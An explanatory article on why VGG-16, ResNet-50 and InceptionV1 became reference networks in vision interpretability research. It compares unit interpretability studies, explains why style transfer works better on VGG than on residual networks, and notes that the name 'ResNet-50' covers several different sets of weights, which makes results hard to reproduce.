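VGG-16, ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 became reference networks mostly for practical reasons. VGG-16 has a simple structure, InceptionV1 is small enough to study unit by unit, and ResNet-50 has public weights and many variants that differ in one design choice. Studies that share a network are easier to compare, but their findings may not hold for other networks. Some methods also work best on the network they were developed on.

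### How each network became standard

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was the usual choice before these three. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) still uses AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters, as its example of a widely used network that is hard to understand. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published the first saliency maps in 2013, a year before Simonyan and Zisserman introduced VGG-16.

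VGG-16 is convenient for attribution because its layers form a single sequence. A method needs rules for convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, but not for branches or additions. Grad-CAM could explain VGG-16 without replacing its fully connected head, which CAM could not do. The 2016 paper that introduced Grad-CAM used VGG-16 in many of its experiments.

VGG also became standard in style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) calls VGG-19 the network of choice and notes that all earlier algorithms used trained VGG networks. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) still uses VGG-19 as its baseline.

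InceptionV1 became a usual reference network because of feature visualization, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to activate a chosen unit more strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) developed this technique on InceptionV1, under its other name, GoogLeNet. An online appendix shows images for all the units in nine of the network's layers. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) then examined how these units contribute to the network's decisions.

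The Circuits project, which began in 2020, tried to understand InceptionV1 completely, including the connections between units. Its introduction in the online journal Distill gives size as a reason for choosing this network. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, which is many but "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took their examples in *Zoom In* from InceptionV1 "for now" and expected their claims to hold for other networks.

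Hesse and colleagues give two reasons for using ResNet-50. Many studies already use it, so new findings apply to a large body of earlier work, and it has many variants, so researchers can change one design choice at a time. They therefore start from ResNet-50 in all their comparisons of depth, width, normalization and biases.

### Which network has the most interpretable units?

Two large studies compared the units of these networks and came to different conclusions. In the earlier one, *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted how many human concepts the units match. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels more than 1,000 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

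For each unit, which here means one channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and compared the area above this level with the area of each concept:

IoU = area in both / area in at least one.

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU (intersection over union) between its highly active area and the concept's area is above 0.04. Suppose a unit is highly active on 10,000 pixels, a concept covers 20,000, and 1,500 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 1,500/28,500, or about 0.053, so the unit passes even though 85% of its active area lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that stricter or looser thresholds change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

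"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) scored each network by how many different concepts have a detector in its last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 came first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The paper suggests that deeper architectures allow more interpretable units, but GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, ranks below VGG-16, with 16.

The number of channels may explain part of the ranking. The last convolutional layer has 256 channels in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16, 1,024 in GoogLeNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues tripled the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and gave the network a pooled head, many more detectors appeared. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts. Width could have helped ResNet-152, but it can't explain why VGG-16 beat GoogLeNet.

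Adding batch normalization to AlexNet had the opposite effect, significantly reducing the number of concept detectors while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix concepts across channels. They found that mixing the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation left it with 80% fewer concept detectors, although the layer still contained exactly the same information. ResNet-152 uses batch normalization and still ranked first, so a ranking of whole architectures can hide the effect of a single design choice.

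The later study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested whether people could predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

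When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters to GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, did worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not help either. Scores fell sharply for all networks when the two photographs differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

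Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. They helped significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one, and more than with any other network except GoogLeNet. The comparison may favour GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed and tuned feature visualization mostly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two important settings for each network but could not adjust all the others.

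The choice of units could also have favoured GoogLeNet, even in the test with photographs. Following earlier studies, Zimmermann and colleagues took GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of Inception modules. In the other convolutional networks, they also included units from layers inside the blocks, which may be harder to interpret. The conclusion about scale is better supported than GoogLeNet's high rank because it also draws on comparisons among several versions of ResNet-50.

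The two studies are compatible because Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts in one layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units from many layers. A residual network with 2,048 channels can cover more concepts than GoogLeNet even if its typical unit is no clearer.

### Why does style transfer work better on VGG?

Style transfer adjusts an image until its activations resemble those of a content image and its Gram matrices resemble those of a style image. An entry of the Gram matrix multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products:

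G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk,

where F_ik is the value of channel i at position k. If two channels have the values (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 0), their entry is 1·2 + 0·1 + 2·0 = 2. The matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

Neural style transfer with VGG-19 reproduces brush strokes and textures well. With an ordinary ResNet-50, it transfers mostly colours and produces a noisy image. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, suspected that ResNet-50 relies more on non-robust features, which mean little to people. He replaced its weights with those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and left the rest of the code unchanged. The results were much better, almost as good as those from VGG-19 but slightly noisier. To compare the networks fairly, he searched over settings for each image and chose the best result by eye.

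Nakano did not think this explained VGG's success. Earlier studies had found VGG slightly more robust than ResNet, but AlexNet more robust still, and AlexNet was not known to work well for style transfer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the robustness of the layers that define the style may matter more than that of the final prediction. They measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. By this measure, the early layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They also found that style transfer works with AlexNet if it uses the early layers, and that robust layers generally give better results.

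Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the architecture, because VGG works about as well with random weights as with trained ones. Their main experiment is a rare controlled test of residual connections:

- Removing all residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights greatly improved its results.
- Making this network more like VGG, with 3×3 filters in the first layer, simpler blocks and max pooling between stages, brought a smaller improvement.
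- Putting residual connections into the VGG-like network ruined its results again.

This is good evidence that residual connections cause the problem in untrained networks, although the researchers judged these images by eye. The evidence for trained networks is less direct.

They traced the problem to a few very large activations in the later layers. The input to a ResNet-50 block is never negative, so a large value keeps growing unless the block's layers subtract from it. Large activations produce large Gram entries, which dominate the squared error. Suppose two entries should be 100 and 2, and both are off by 10% in the image. The squared errors are 100 and 0.04, so the optimization almost entirely corrects the larger entry and does little to match the rest of the style.

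Moving the residual connection could reduce this growth, but the variant they describe lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 62%. Instead, they left the network unchanged and compressed the large activations by applying a softmax before computing the style and content errors. Online workers then compared pairs of images and chose the one closer to the style image.

| Comparison | Preferred the smoothed version, trained weights | Preferred the smoothed version, random weights |
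| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, smoothed or ordinary | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Wide ResNet, smoothed or ordinary | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Inception v3, smoothed or ordinary | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19, smoothed or ordinary | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 or ordinary VGG-19 | 66.7% | 76.7% |

With smoothing, ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary VGG-19. The gain for Inception v3 suggests that residual connections are not the whole explanation, because that network has parallel branches but no residual connections. Wang and colleagues still group it with networks that have shortcut connections.

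Wang and colleagues found that multiplying all activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked, which raises doubts about the role of the peaks because their relative size doesn't change. A factor of 0.1 divides the content error by 100 and the style error by 10,000, so it changes the balance between them. It also raises the entropy they use to measure how peaked the activations are. When the values (10, 1, 1, 1) become (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), this entropy rises from about 0.003 to about 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall size of the activations may therefore matter as well as the peaks.

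Adversarial training improves style transfer on ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Smoothing also improves it, and leaves the weights unchanged. Nakano also describes earlier work that made networks other than VGG usable by optimizing waves instead of pixels and by shifting, rotating and scaling the image at each step. Good style transfer is evidently possible with residual connections, although they cause trouble for a procedure that researchers developed on VGG.

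### Do findings on a reference network carry over?

The strongest argument for a shared network is that researchers can build on each other's detailed findings. *Feature Visualization* showed in 2017 that unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to both animal faces and car bodies. Three years later, Olah and colleagues used the same unit as their example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. They could also check their account of the network's curve detectors by building artificial ones with hand-set weights and comparing them with the originals. Such work takes so long that few groups could repeat it for every new network.

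Reference networks also need little compute. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 for the single-deletion test in about seven hours, which makes it practical to test 23 attribution methods and many variants of the network.

Some findings hold across several architectures. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Rao and colleagues found that their main results for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 also held for GoogLeNet, ResNeXt and Wide ResNet.

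Findings about how well a method works often depend on the network. Blurring improved input-times-gradient on VGG-19 but not on ResNet-152, and LRP's rules had to be chosen carefully for each architecture. According to Nakano, Chris Olah observed that feature visualization works well on VGG without the extra noise-reduction techniques it needs on other networks. A researcher who worked only on VGG might never have discovered that other networks need them.

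When many studies use the same file of trained weights as well as the same architecture, a quirk of one training run can look like a property of the architecture. The work on initialization noise found that separately trained copies of ResNet-18 can have quite different gradients for the same image, so agreement among studies of one weight file is weaker evidence about the architecture than it seems.

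A reference network is therefore well suited to developing a method or studying a feature closely. A claim about convolutional networks in general also needs tests on other architectures and on separately trained copies of the same network.

### Which networks do researchers use now?

Many studies from 2026 still use the older networks, often alongside newer ones. Göller and colleagues chose VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T as widely studied networks of increasing complexity. They left out Transformers because many attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks, so the methods still influence which networks researchers study.

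Møller and colleagues evaluated the same three families. The studies of chest X-rays and industrial inspection used other versions of these networks, such as InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 and ResNet-18.

InceptionV1 is also still useful for testing new interpretability methods, because researchers already know many of its features. For example, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 to separate the features that its polysemantic neurons mix. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

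### Which ResNet-50?

The name "ResNet-50" does not identify a network precisely enough to reproduce a result. The following networks all go by that name.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Torchvision, original weights | 76.1% |
| Torchvision, newer weights | 80.9% |
| Modern training by Liu and colleagues | 78.8% |
| Fine-tuned on deleted patches by Hesse and colleagues | 76.9% |
| Adversarially trained, in the study by Nourelahi and colleagues | 56.3% |

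The two sets of torchvision weights, IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2, have the same architecture. IMAGENET1K_V2 was trained for much longer, with stronger changes to the training images and with label smoothing, which discourages the network from being fully confident. Since confidence affects insertion and deletion scores, the two sets could get different scores even if their attribution maps were equally correct. Hesse and colleagues measured 76.12% accuracy for their network before fine-tuning, which suggests they used IMAGENET1K_V1.

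Readers can easily load the wrong set of weights by accident. In torchvision, the older option "pretrained=True" loads the original ResNet-50 weights, while "DEFAULT" loads the newer ones. Zennit's tutorial uses "DEFAULT" for ResNet-18, which has only one set of ImageNet weights. A reader who follows its suggestion to substitute another ResNet and picks ResNet-50 gets the newer weights without having chosen them. The tutorial also leaves trained weights off by default, so its code produces maps of an untrained network unless the reader changes that setting.

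Version numbers are also confusing because they refer to different things. "ResNet v1.5" refers to the position of the stride within a block, "ResNet50V2" to an architecture with normalization and ReLU before the convolutions, and "IMAGENET1K_V2" only to a set of weights. The name InceptionV1 is also used for different networks. Torchvision's version, GoogLeNet, adds batch normalization and uses 3×3 filters where the original design has 5×5 ones. It was also trained separately from the network in the Circuits project, so unit 55 of layer 4e may not detect the same things in both.

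A study needs to name the software library, architecture version and exact weights, and to describe the training procedure if the weights are new. It should also report any fine-tuning or replaced layers, and how the images were resized, cropped and normalized. For example, another researcher could load the same network and prepare its inputs the same way from the description "torchvision ResNet-50 with IMAGENET1K_V1 weights, no fine-tuning, shorter side resized to 256 pixels, central 224×224 crop, standard ImageNet normalization".
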